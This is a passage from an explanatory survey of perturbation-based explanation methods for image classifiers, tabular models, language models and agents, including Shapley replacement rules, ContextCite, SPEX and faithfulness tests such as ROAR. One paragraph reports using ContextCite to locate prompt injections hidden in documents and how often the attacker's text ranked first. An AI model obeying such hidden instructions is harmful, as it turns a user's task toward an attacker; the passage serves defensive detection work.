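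Convolutional networks have no set of tokens to shorten, because they slide filters across a complete image. In October 2025 Chanchal and colleagues proposed a way to get a similar effect, Activation-Deactivation, in which the mask travels through the network along with the image:

1. Run a layer of the network on the image as usual.
2. For each position in the layer's output, calculate what share of the area that feeds into it is visible.
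3. Set the output to zero wherever this share is no higher than a threshold. They used a threshold of zero, which switches off only the positions that depend entirely on hidden areas.
4. Pass the result and the updated mask on to the next layer, and repeat.

If the mask hides nothing, the network behaves exactly as before. An earlier tool with the same aim, LayerMask, doesn't guarantee this.

Chanchal and colleagues compared Activation-Deactivation with several fill colours on three convolutional networks, using 150 images from each of three datasets. With each method, they searched for a small set of pixels that was enough to produce the original label. They then pasted the set onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the network still gave that label. Activation-Deactivation beat the fill colours by 30% to 40% on average. Its pixel sets were also up to 22% more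 likely to get the same label from a different network. No fill colour was best throughout.

The sets were much less robust on real photographs of other classes. Even sets that had kept 90% of the classifier's original confidence transferred their label to only about a fifth of the photographs. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a plain background gives the classifier almost no evidence, so a few pixels can easily decide the label, whereas a photograph has evidence of its own.

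The robustness tests are still stronger evidence for the method than the ibex photograph. Only this method's pixel set included any of the animal, but a classifier may really rely on the background, so the other pixel sets aren't necessarily wrong. At the edge of a mask, some positions depend on both hidden and visible pixels, and hidden evidence leaks through them. This is a particular problem for masks made of many scattered pixels, which have edges almost everywhere. The method also still uses a replacement value, zero, although it does so inside the network, where zeros are more common than black squares are in photographs. So far the method works only for convolutional networks.

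### Marginal or conditional replacement?

For tabular data, the choice of what to fill in has become a dispute over what an explanation should mean. A small example shows most of the dispute. Let f = x₁, so that the model ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 or 0 with equal probability. We want Shapley values for the input (1, 1).

| Features kept | Output, marginal replacement | Output, conditional replacement |
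|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when x₂ is kept and x₁ is missing. Marginal replacement draws x₁ independently of x₂, which gives an average of 1/2. Conditional replacement draws x₁ given that x₂ = 1, so x₁ must also be 1.

Under marginal replacement, x₁ raises the output by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1/2 and that of x₂ is 0. Under conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4.

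Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for marginal replacement. A score of 1/4 for a feature that the model never uses seems plainly wrong to them. They think the mistake comes from confusing observing a value with setting it. Observing that x₂ is 1 tells us something about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 in the model's input doesn't change x₁.

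They therefore distinguish a person's real characteristics from the entries that someone types into the program. The entries cause the output, and this is true however the characteristics affect one another in the world. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) means setting a value, the average output after setting the features in S is

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

This is marginal replacement, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an easily computed approximation to SHAP's conditional definition. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional definition was wrong and should have been marginal. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" the software by making it conditional.

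In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against marginal replacement because it often produces inputs outside the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real data lie. They demonstrated the harm with artificial data in which the 20 features of a normal row are either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five features have the opposite value from the rest. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores.

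A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds failed when it had more. Conditional explanations failed far less often, because marginal replacement combines part of one row with part of another. Combining part of a row of zeros with part of a row of ones creates a new outlier of the kind the calculation is supposed to explain.

Their other main argument is that models that behave alike should get the same explanation. In the tiny example, f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output for every row that can occur. Marginal replacement still gives all the credit to x₁ for f and to x₂ for g, while conditional replacement explains both models in the same way.

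Frye and colleagues show why this matters with a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex, combined over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. The network could presumably infer sex from other entries, such as "husband" or "wife".

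Covert and colleagues add an argument for conditional replacement based on the rules of probability. If a model outputs the probability of some outcome, v(S) can naturally be read as the probability of that outcome for someone who knows only the features in S. It must then equal the average of the full predictions, weighted by how likely each is given those features, and only conditional replacement always satisfies this. In the tiny example, someone who knows that x₂ = 1 can be certain of the outcome, so the marginal value of 1/2 is not a coherent belief.

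Janzing and colleagues could accept every step of this argument, because their v(S) is the average output of a program after someone has fixed some of its inputs, not a belief. The argument therefore shows what follows if an explanation is about information, but not that an explanation should be about information.

The tiny example also shows why a perfect compromise is impossible. The models x₁ and x₂ differ only for inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Finding out which entry the model reads requires trying such an input, but a complex model's response to an input unlike its training data may be meaningless. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) agree that marginal values can depend on irrelevant behaviour outside the data, but they say that conditional values depend too much on the data's distribution and can mislead. They propose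 still setting values, but running the model only near real data. This may help when features are loosely related, but no method that stays on the data can separate x₁ from x₂ in the tiny example.

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement should therefore depend on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether the census network uses the entry for sex needs marginal replacement. Conditional replacement is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the network's predictions carry information about sex. Chen and colleagues, who contrasted the rejected loan applicant with the cancer researcher, drew the same distinction in their paper's title, between explanations that are true to the model and explanations that are true to the data.

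Neither rule measures how the output would change if someone changed a characteristic in the real world and the others responded. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by counting both a feature's direct effect and its indirect effect through other features, which requires knowing which feature causes which. If x₁ causes x₂ in the tiny example, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the values are 1/2 and 0, as with marginal replacement. If x₂ causes x₁, the values are 1/4 and 1/4.

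Conditional replacement is also harder in practice, because the analyst has to estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones for every set S. Errors in this estimate cause errors in the explanation. Marginal replacement, by contrast, only needs rows from the dataset.

### Training the model to expect gaps

In a third approach, the developer blanks out a random selection of features in each training example, so the model learns to predict from the rest. To remove a feature later, the analyst blanks it out in the same way. Inputs with blanks are then no longer unlike the training data, and one model handles every set S. Training a separate model for each set soon becomes impractical. Frye and colleagues needed 1,024 random forests for a dataset with ten features.

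This approach is close to conditional replacement. If x₁ is blank, a model's best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same x₂. Covert and colleagues prove that several removal rules of this kind approximate conditional replacement when the models are good enough.

Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network's labels changed much less when patches were removed, and the regions LIME identified now affected its predictions more than random regions did. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Retraining also requires the training data and permission to change the model, which someone who can only query it doesn't have. It can also reduce accuracy on intact inputs, as it did when Carter and colleagues trained with blanked pixels.

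A more basic problem is that the explanation describes the retrained model instead of the original. In the tiny example, the original model uses only x₁. A model trained with gaps would learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ is blank, and its Shapley values would be 1/4 and 1/4. These values are correct for the new model but wrong for the original, which doesn't use x₂. If the developer deploys the retrained model, the explanation matches the model in use. Someone explaining an existing model can instead leave it unchanged and train a second model to predict its outputs from incomplete inputs. Frye and colleagues use a method like this to estimate conditional values, but any errors in the second model's predictions carry over into the scores.

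Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a fix that takes less computation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. MCal replaces the model's raw class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected predictions for masked inputs match the model's original predictions for intact ones as closely as possible. With two classes there are six numbers to fit, but with 1,000 classes there are about a million, and the correction can overfit. The analyst needs the model's class scores for many intact and masked inputs but doesn't need access to its internals.

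In tests on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, the method often reduced the bias more than retraining did, or than hiding the patches inside a vision transformer, although retraining was best for the brain scans. Some models have a built-in way to handle missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of the tables.

Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking, and counts any change as bias. If half the scans show tumours and masking lowers the share of "tumour" predictions to 20%, the measure rises from 0 to 0.19. But some masks will have covered the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable prediction from what is still visible. MCal's training has the same flaw, because it trains the model to predict the original label even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it.

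## How are these methods applied to text and large language models?

Text is easier to divide than a photograph because it already consists of separate units. An analyst can remove documents, sentences, words or tokens (the units a language model processes, often words or parts of words). Smaller units give more precise explanations but need more queries. An analyst will probably remove words to find out why a classifier labelled a film review positive, but can remove whole sentences or articles to find out where an answer came from.

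### Three ways to remove a word

The analyst can delete a word, replace it with a placeholder token, or substitute another word. Suppose a classifier gives "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentence from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table shows made-up leave-one-out scores for "never".

| Removal | What the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Score of "never" |
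|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Her acting fails to impress | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Placeholder | Her acting (placeholder) fails to impress | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Substitution | Her acting rarely fails to impress | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Substitution | Her acting often fails to impress | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence that makes the opposite claim, so the model is reading different information more than it is missing information. Replacing the word with a placeholder avoids this only if the model has learned to treat the placeholder as a gap. Substituting another word keeps the sentence natural, but the score then depends on the substitute. If "rarely" and "often" were the only candidates and equally likely, the average output would be 0.50 and "never" would score 0.45.

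### Erasing words from reviews

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made removal a general method for studying language networks. They erased words, individual numbers in the vectors that represent words, and units inside the network. Their score for a word is the relative rise in the network's loss, where the loss is −log of the probability of the correct label:

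importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

Li and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but this version fits the scores they report. On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" scored highest for their best network, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. The word scored 104 for that network, compared with 3.3 for a simpler recurrent network. They conclude that the LSTM is more sensitive to words that express sentiment.

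This comparison is hard to interpret because the score divides the change in loss by the original loss. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.999 to 0.9, the loss becomes about 105 times as large, which gives the word a score of 104. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives a score of only 1.4. The LSTM's high scores may therefore partly reflect its high initial confidence.

The negative scores are more useful because they identify words that mislead the network. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" cut the loss by 82%, apparently because the network had treated the word as criticism. Erasing "enjoying" from a review whose writer thought "i should be enjoying this" cut the loss by 81%.

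Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a label, the textual counterpart of a smallest destroying region. They trained a second network to choose the words, rewarding it with 1/(number of words removed) if the label changed and penalizing scattered choices. On hotel reviews, this network had to remove more words to change the LSTM's ratings than to change a memory network's, and for the LSTM it sometimes removed remarks about the wrong aspect of the hotel. They take this as a sign that the memory network is easier to interpret. It could also mean that the LSTM confused the aspects, since it rated rooms correctly only 29.8% of the time, against 39.4% for the memory network.

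### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that, contrary to what one would expect, the words that survive repeated removal are not the ones that matter. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients, which selected the same words as leaving out each word in turn. To find shorter inputs, they kept several candidates at each step.

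In one example, a model reads a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks, shortening only part of the input in each. For each task, they gave 200 original inputs to one group of people and the shortened versions to another.

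| Task | Part shortened | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a paragraph | Question | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Second sentence | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Answering about a picture | Question | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The human scores for the second task are for pairs where the sentence follows. When people had to choose between a reduced input and one with random words removed, they picked each about half the time.

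Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models were never trained to be uncertain about nonsense, so their confidence stays high on inputs unlike their training data, much as it did for the nearly blank pictures of Carter and colleagues. But one example suggests that strange inputs are not the whole explanation. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave the practice grounds of two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. The question was still almost intact, so the model probably relied little on the team's name in the full question too. A low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" would then correctly reflect a flaw in the model.

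Further training can reduce the problem. After Feng and colleagues trained the paragraph model further to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%.

### What to measure when the output is text

A classifier returns a score for each class, so the analyst can track how one class's score changes with each mask. A large language model instead generates its answer token by token, and the answer may differ between runs of the same prompt, so the analyst first has to turn the answer into a number that can be compared across prompts.

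One way is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is after each removal. For an answer R made of tokens r₁, …, r_m,

log p(R | input) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | input, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The model scores an existing answer instead of writing a new one. Suppose the answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. If removing a sentence lowers the second token's probability to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.045 and its log-probability falls by log 8, or about 2.1.

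The other way is to have the model answer again after each removal and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Kang and colleagues mention doing this by comparing numerical representations of the two answers, or with BERTScore, which matches the answers token by token.

The original answer can become less probable after a removal only because a different wording has become more probable, such as "it came out in 2011" instead of "the release date was 2011". Generating a new answer and measuring its similarity to the original can allow for this, but the measure may treat "2011" and "2012" as nearly the same answer. It also misses gradual changes. If a removal lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always gives its most probable answer repeats it word for word, and the removed sentence scores zero. If the model picks its words at random, its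 answers vary even when nothing is removed, so the analyst needs several answers for each mask and for the intact prompt.

The log-probability is usually the better target, but it requires an interface that can score a text the user supplies. If the interface returns only text, the analyst has to compare newly generated answers. For a true-or-false question, the analyst can also run each input a hundred times and count the answers. This estimates the probability of "true" with a typical error of at most 0.05, but takes a hundred times as many queries. Some interfaces also report the log-probabilities of possible next tokens, which is enough for one-word answers. Kang and colleagues used them to study OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini, subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".

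### ContextCite

People often give a language model articles and ask it a question about them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace the answer back to particular sentences in those articles, which together form the context:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with a probability of ½, delete the others, and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
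3. Repeat with other random masks, 32 in the cheapest version.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear fit.
5. Fit a linear model with the lasso and use its weights, most of which are zero, as the sentences' scores.

This method is close to LIME with equal weights for all masks. To explain only one statement in a long answer, the analyst uses the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it. The analyst can reuse the same runs for every statement.

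In one example, 32 runs were enough to estimate a weight for each of the 98 sentences in a context about the weather in Antarctica. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs. The lasso can if only a few sentences matter, because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer in this example, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

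To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. They also checked whether the scores could rank the effects of new random masks. They tested two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose contexts averaged 32 to 166 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

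Leave-one-out always finds the single sentence whose deletion matters most, but on the dataset with the longest contexts it needs an average of 166 model runs. ContextCite uses 32, so an explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a guarantee for models that meet a mathematical definition of stability. It also lists methods that reduce computation by reusing stored computations, moving from large passages to smaller ones, or querying a substitute model.

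Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. For one kind of attack on Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction ranked first in 90 of 91 successful cases. On two sets of about twenty attacks on Phi-3-mini, it ranked first in 90% and 85% of cases. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire ranked first, ahead of the attacker's text. That ranking was probably correct, because the model refused even without the attacker's text.

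As with LIME, the linear fit can fail, for example when several sentences contain the same fact, so it is worth testing the fit on a few held-out masks. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If "Charlie lives in New York" comes between a sentence about John and one that begins with "He", deleting it makes "He" refer to John.

### Dependence on a source is not support from it

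A high ContextCite score means that the model was less likely to give the answer without the sentence, but the sentence may still contradict the answer. If an article reports that a company lost $5 million and the model writes that it earned $5 million, the misread sentence should score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of scoring contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks for sentences that support a statement. Conversely, a sentence that states the answer plainly may score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

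To help catch errors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences from the context and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. Its replies separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it had the whole context.

A source can also get a low score because the answer has already repeated its information. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement depends on the birth year given in the context, but the first statement already includes that year. If the first statement is held fixed, deleting the source barely affects the second.

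Even a large drop doesn't show what the model did with a sentence. It may have copied the year, calculated an age from it, or recognised the person and recalled the age from training. Changing 1990 to 1980 in the source and letting the model write a new answer would distinguish some of these possibilities. If the age rose by ten, the model used the year. The test wouldn't show how it did the subtraction, because different internal computations can produce the same answers for every change tested.

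### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

"Never fails" has a meaning that neither word has alone. In a simplified version, a classifier outputs 1 (positive) if both words are visible or both are hidden, and −1 if only one is visible. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 2, while a linear fit to all four masks gives each a score of 0. Neither method shows that the effect of each word depends on whether the other is visible.

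SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues introduced, finds such combinations among hundreds of words by assuming that few of them matter. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each set T of inputs:

f(mask) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of inputs in T that the mask hides)

This is a Fourier transform for masks. In the simplified example, the single term F(never, fails) = 1 describes the model completely. SPEX searches for the large terms as follows.

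1. It queries the model with masks arranged so that all the terms collapse into 256 sums. Since few terms are large, many sums contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the queries with a chosen set of inputs switched between hidden and visible. This reverses the sign of a term if the set includes an odd number of that term's inputs. The pattern of signs over several such sets identifies the term, by means of an error-correcting code from digital communications.
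3. It subtracts the terms it has found from the sums and searches again, until it finds no more.

SPEX needs many queries even for short texts, but the number grows slowly as texts get longer. In the main experiments, it used about 28,000 queries for 37 to 92 inputs and 43,000 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. The table shows the share of the variation in the model's output that each explanation predicted on 10,000 new random masks, where 1 is perfect.

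| Task and unit | Inputs | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph, words | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Questions about several articles, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX scores highest in every row, but it explains only half of the variation for the paragraph questions. Shapley values often scored below zero on this test, which is not surprising, since they are meant to divide up the full output rather than predict the output for other masks.

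In one question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that such annotations list the sentences without showing how they combine, so they can't confirm the interactions SPEX identifies. It also cautions that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

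Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trivial version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, the researchers found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards this error. These words come from the original puzzle, and the researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. This is plausible, but the result only identifies which words led to the error and doesn't show that the model was recalling the familiar version.

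*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries by adding a second assumption, that if a combination of inputs matters, so do smaller combinations within it. The researchers checked this on 20 samples from film reviews and captioned pictures. When they dropped one input from the most important combinations, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the most important. Boosted decision trees find such patterns easily because they add one input at a time. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs for random masks, converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest terms, of which about 200 were enough.

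ProxySPEX was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX was also 15% to 25% more accurate than a lasso fit without combinations. But the trees did badly on artificial functions in which combinations of five inputs mattered and smaller ones did not. The simplified "never fails" classifier breaks the assumption in the same way, because neither word has any effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's predictions. This seems to be less of a problem with real reviews, since most words with a strong joint effect also have some effect of their own.

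### Removing steps from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Analysts can remove or change these steps as they would sentences in an article. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how each step affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, the resulting scores predicted the effects of perturbations better than the alternatives.

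Changing a step in a model's written reasoning can reveal more than deleting it. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model has written that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. The researchers change this to buying 7 and having 12. The later reasoning depends on the written step if the model continues with 12, but not if it continues with 8 without comment. The model may also explicitly correct the mistake, which shows that it used the step but checked it against the problem.

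Many reasoning steps may come too late to affect a model's answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point at which a model, if made to answer immediately, already gives its final answer. Text after that point had little or no influence on the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise. When models were given written reasoning with more and more cut from the end, their accuracy fell almost linearly. Removing only the sentences that state the answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words, made little or no difference.

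The two findings may be compatible. If the point at which a model commits to an answer varies between problems, average accuracy will fall smoothly even though each answer changes abruptly. Both findings show that the text a model wrote after that point hardly affected its answer, but not that the model did no further reasoning.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching files or cancelling a booking. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into user requests, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, so that an analyst can score how much each part contributed to an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates the reasons for choosing a tool from the origin of the identifier passed to it, which a single list of scores would mix together. For example, if an agent cancels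 the wrong booking, the customer's request may explain the cancellation, while an earlier search result explains the booking number.

Removing part of an agent's history and scoring the recorded action measures only the immediate effect. To measure the effect on the rest of the task, the analyst has to restore the agent and its surroundings to an earlier state and let the agent continue from there. *TRACER* (2026) does this for a system that shortens tool outputs to save space. It runs the agent twice from the same saved state, once with the system's usual shortening and once with one tool's output in full, and compares the cost of what follows. It averages this comparison over three pairs of runs, with matching random seeds within each pair so that chance affects both runs alike.

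They used these replays to check a model that predicts the effects without running the agent. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured effects and were in the right direction 84% of the time. That may be accurate enough to decide which outputs to shorten, but someone investigating one harmful action would still need the replay.

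## How can one tell whether a perturbation explanation is right?

Researchers can't check the explanation of an ordinary prediction against a known correct answer, because they don't already know which features the model relied on. They therefore tend to test explanations the way Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite, by removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how far the output falls.

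### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard curves, deletion and insertion, together with RISE, their method of averaging over random masks. For the deletion curve, the analyst removes features from the intact input, most important first, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, the analyst starts with every feature hidden and restores them in the same order, and a large area is better.

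The made-up dog photograph used earlier to compare masking methods has four patches, so each curve has five points. Its "dog" score is 0.6 if at least one of the two eyes is visible, plus 0.2 if the collar is visible. Shapley values rank the eyes first, then the collar, then the background. Removing patches in that order gives scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, because the second eye makes up for the loss of the first. With straight lines between the points and the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area is

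(½ · 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 + ½ · 0) / 4 = 0.35

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, eye, collar, background (Shapley) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Collar, eye, eye, background (LIME) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Eye, collar, eye, background | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.65 |

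The Shapley order beats LIME's on both curves. The third order has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. It reveals one eye and the collar early, and these are enough for the full score, but it removes the second eye late. No order of these patches is best on both curves, for the same reason that the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region can differ.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write that the two areas always add up to 1 if the analyst uses the same fill for both, but in the table the sum changes with the order. Their formula for deletion removes the least important features first, so it traces the insertion curve in reverse. With the usual order of removal, the curves are two separate tests. Both ignore the size of the scores, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged.

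### Grading hiding by hiding

The deletion curve tests a RISE map by hiding pixels, which is also how RISE makes the map. If both use the same fill, the test can confirm an error in the map. In the dog photograph, a grey square on the lawn lowered the "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.6, but a patch of different grass left it at 0.9. An occlusion map made with grey squares would rank that part of the lawn highly. A deletion test that also used grey would find that hiding the lawn lowers the score, and would wrongly support the map. The error would show up only if the test used a different fill, such as other grass.

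Møller and colleagues trained a network to score well on the deletion and insertion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, ranks the pixels of each image. During training, they kept the top-ranked pixels, replaced the rest with black, a blur or random noise, and adjusted the ranking network to raise the probability of the original class. Training requires the explained model's gradients, so the method isn't black-box. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, using black for the deletion curve and a blur for the insertion curve. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area. Integrated Gradients, the third method, averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

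| Explained network | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM had the best score on three networks but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes fails because it predicts the ranking without testing that ranking on the given image.

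A version of the method trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the version trained with all three fills, even though the grading used no noise. This is some evidence that the method hasn't learned the quirks of the grading fills. But the choice of fill still affected the grades, as Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ConvNeXt was 0.199 when black was the only fill and 0.063 when blur was. All three fills also produce images unlike the training data, so agreement between them doesn't show how the network treats an ordinary photograph.

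Møller and colleagues also used a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The analyst scrambles the network's weights and makes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't describe anything the network has learned. The rank correlation between the two maps averaged 0.05 for Ra-NEM and −0.02 for RISE, so both passed. This is a weak test. The false map of the lawn would probably pass too, because a network's reaction to grey squares also depends on its weights.

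### Remove, retrain and measure again

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making the fill familiar to the network. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%, with a constant value.
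3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for larger shares of the pixels, with several training runs for each. Hooker and colleagues used five.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The new network was trained on data containing the fill, so the fall should come from lost information rather than from the fill being unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data by removing the useless features first. After retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

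On large sets of photographs, they found that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. The exceptions were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. Later tests on CIFAR-10's small images also found large differences between methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues were among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports poor results for Integrated Gradients, although that method satisfies several formal axioms. The paper's test required training 120 networks, to cover eight methods and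 five shares of pixels with three runs of each combination, and was impractical to repeat on ImageNet.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore mostly measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is always equal to x₁. A correct explanation ranks x₁ first. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model learns to use x₂ and its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct explanation the same score as one that ranks a useless feature first. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

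The retrained network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which Srinivas and Fleuret mention as an additional cue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). If a map traces a dog exactly, removing the pixels it marks leaves a dog-shaped hole, from which a network could still recognise the dog. The map would then score poorly even though it was precise.

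This may be part of why ROAR seems to favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Similarly, in the 2021 CIFAR-10 test, the researchers' own method did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but about as well after they smoothed its maps. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, so a test that rewards blurring is partly measuring something other than faithfulness.

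### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by explaining a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words from any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. On average, it found over 90% of them. Frye and colleagues ran the same type of test with artificial outliers, which exposed the failures of marginal replacement.

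For images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Researchers can remove a bird's beak before the computer draws the picture, so the image looks natural and they don't have to decide what to paint over the beak.

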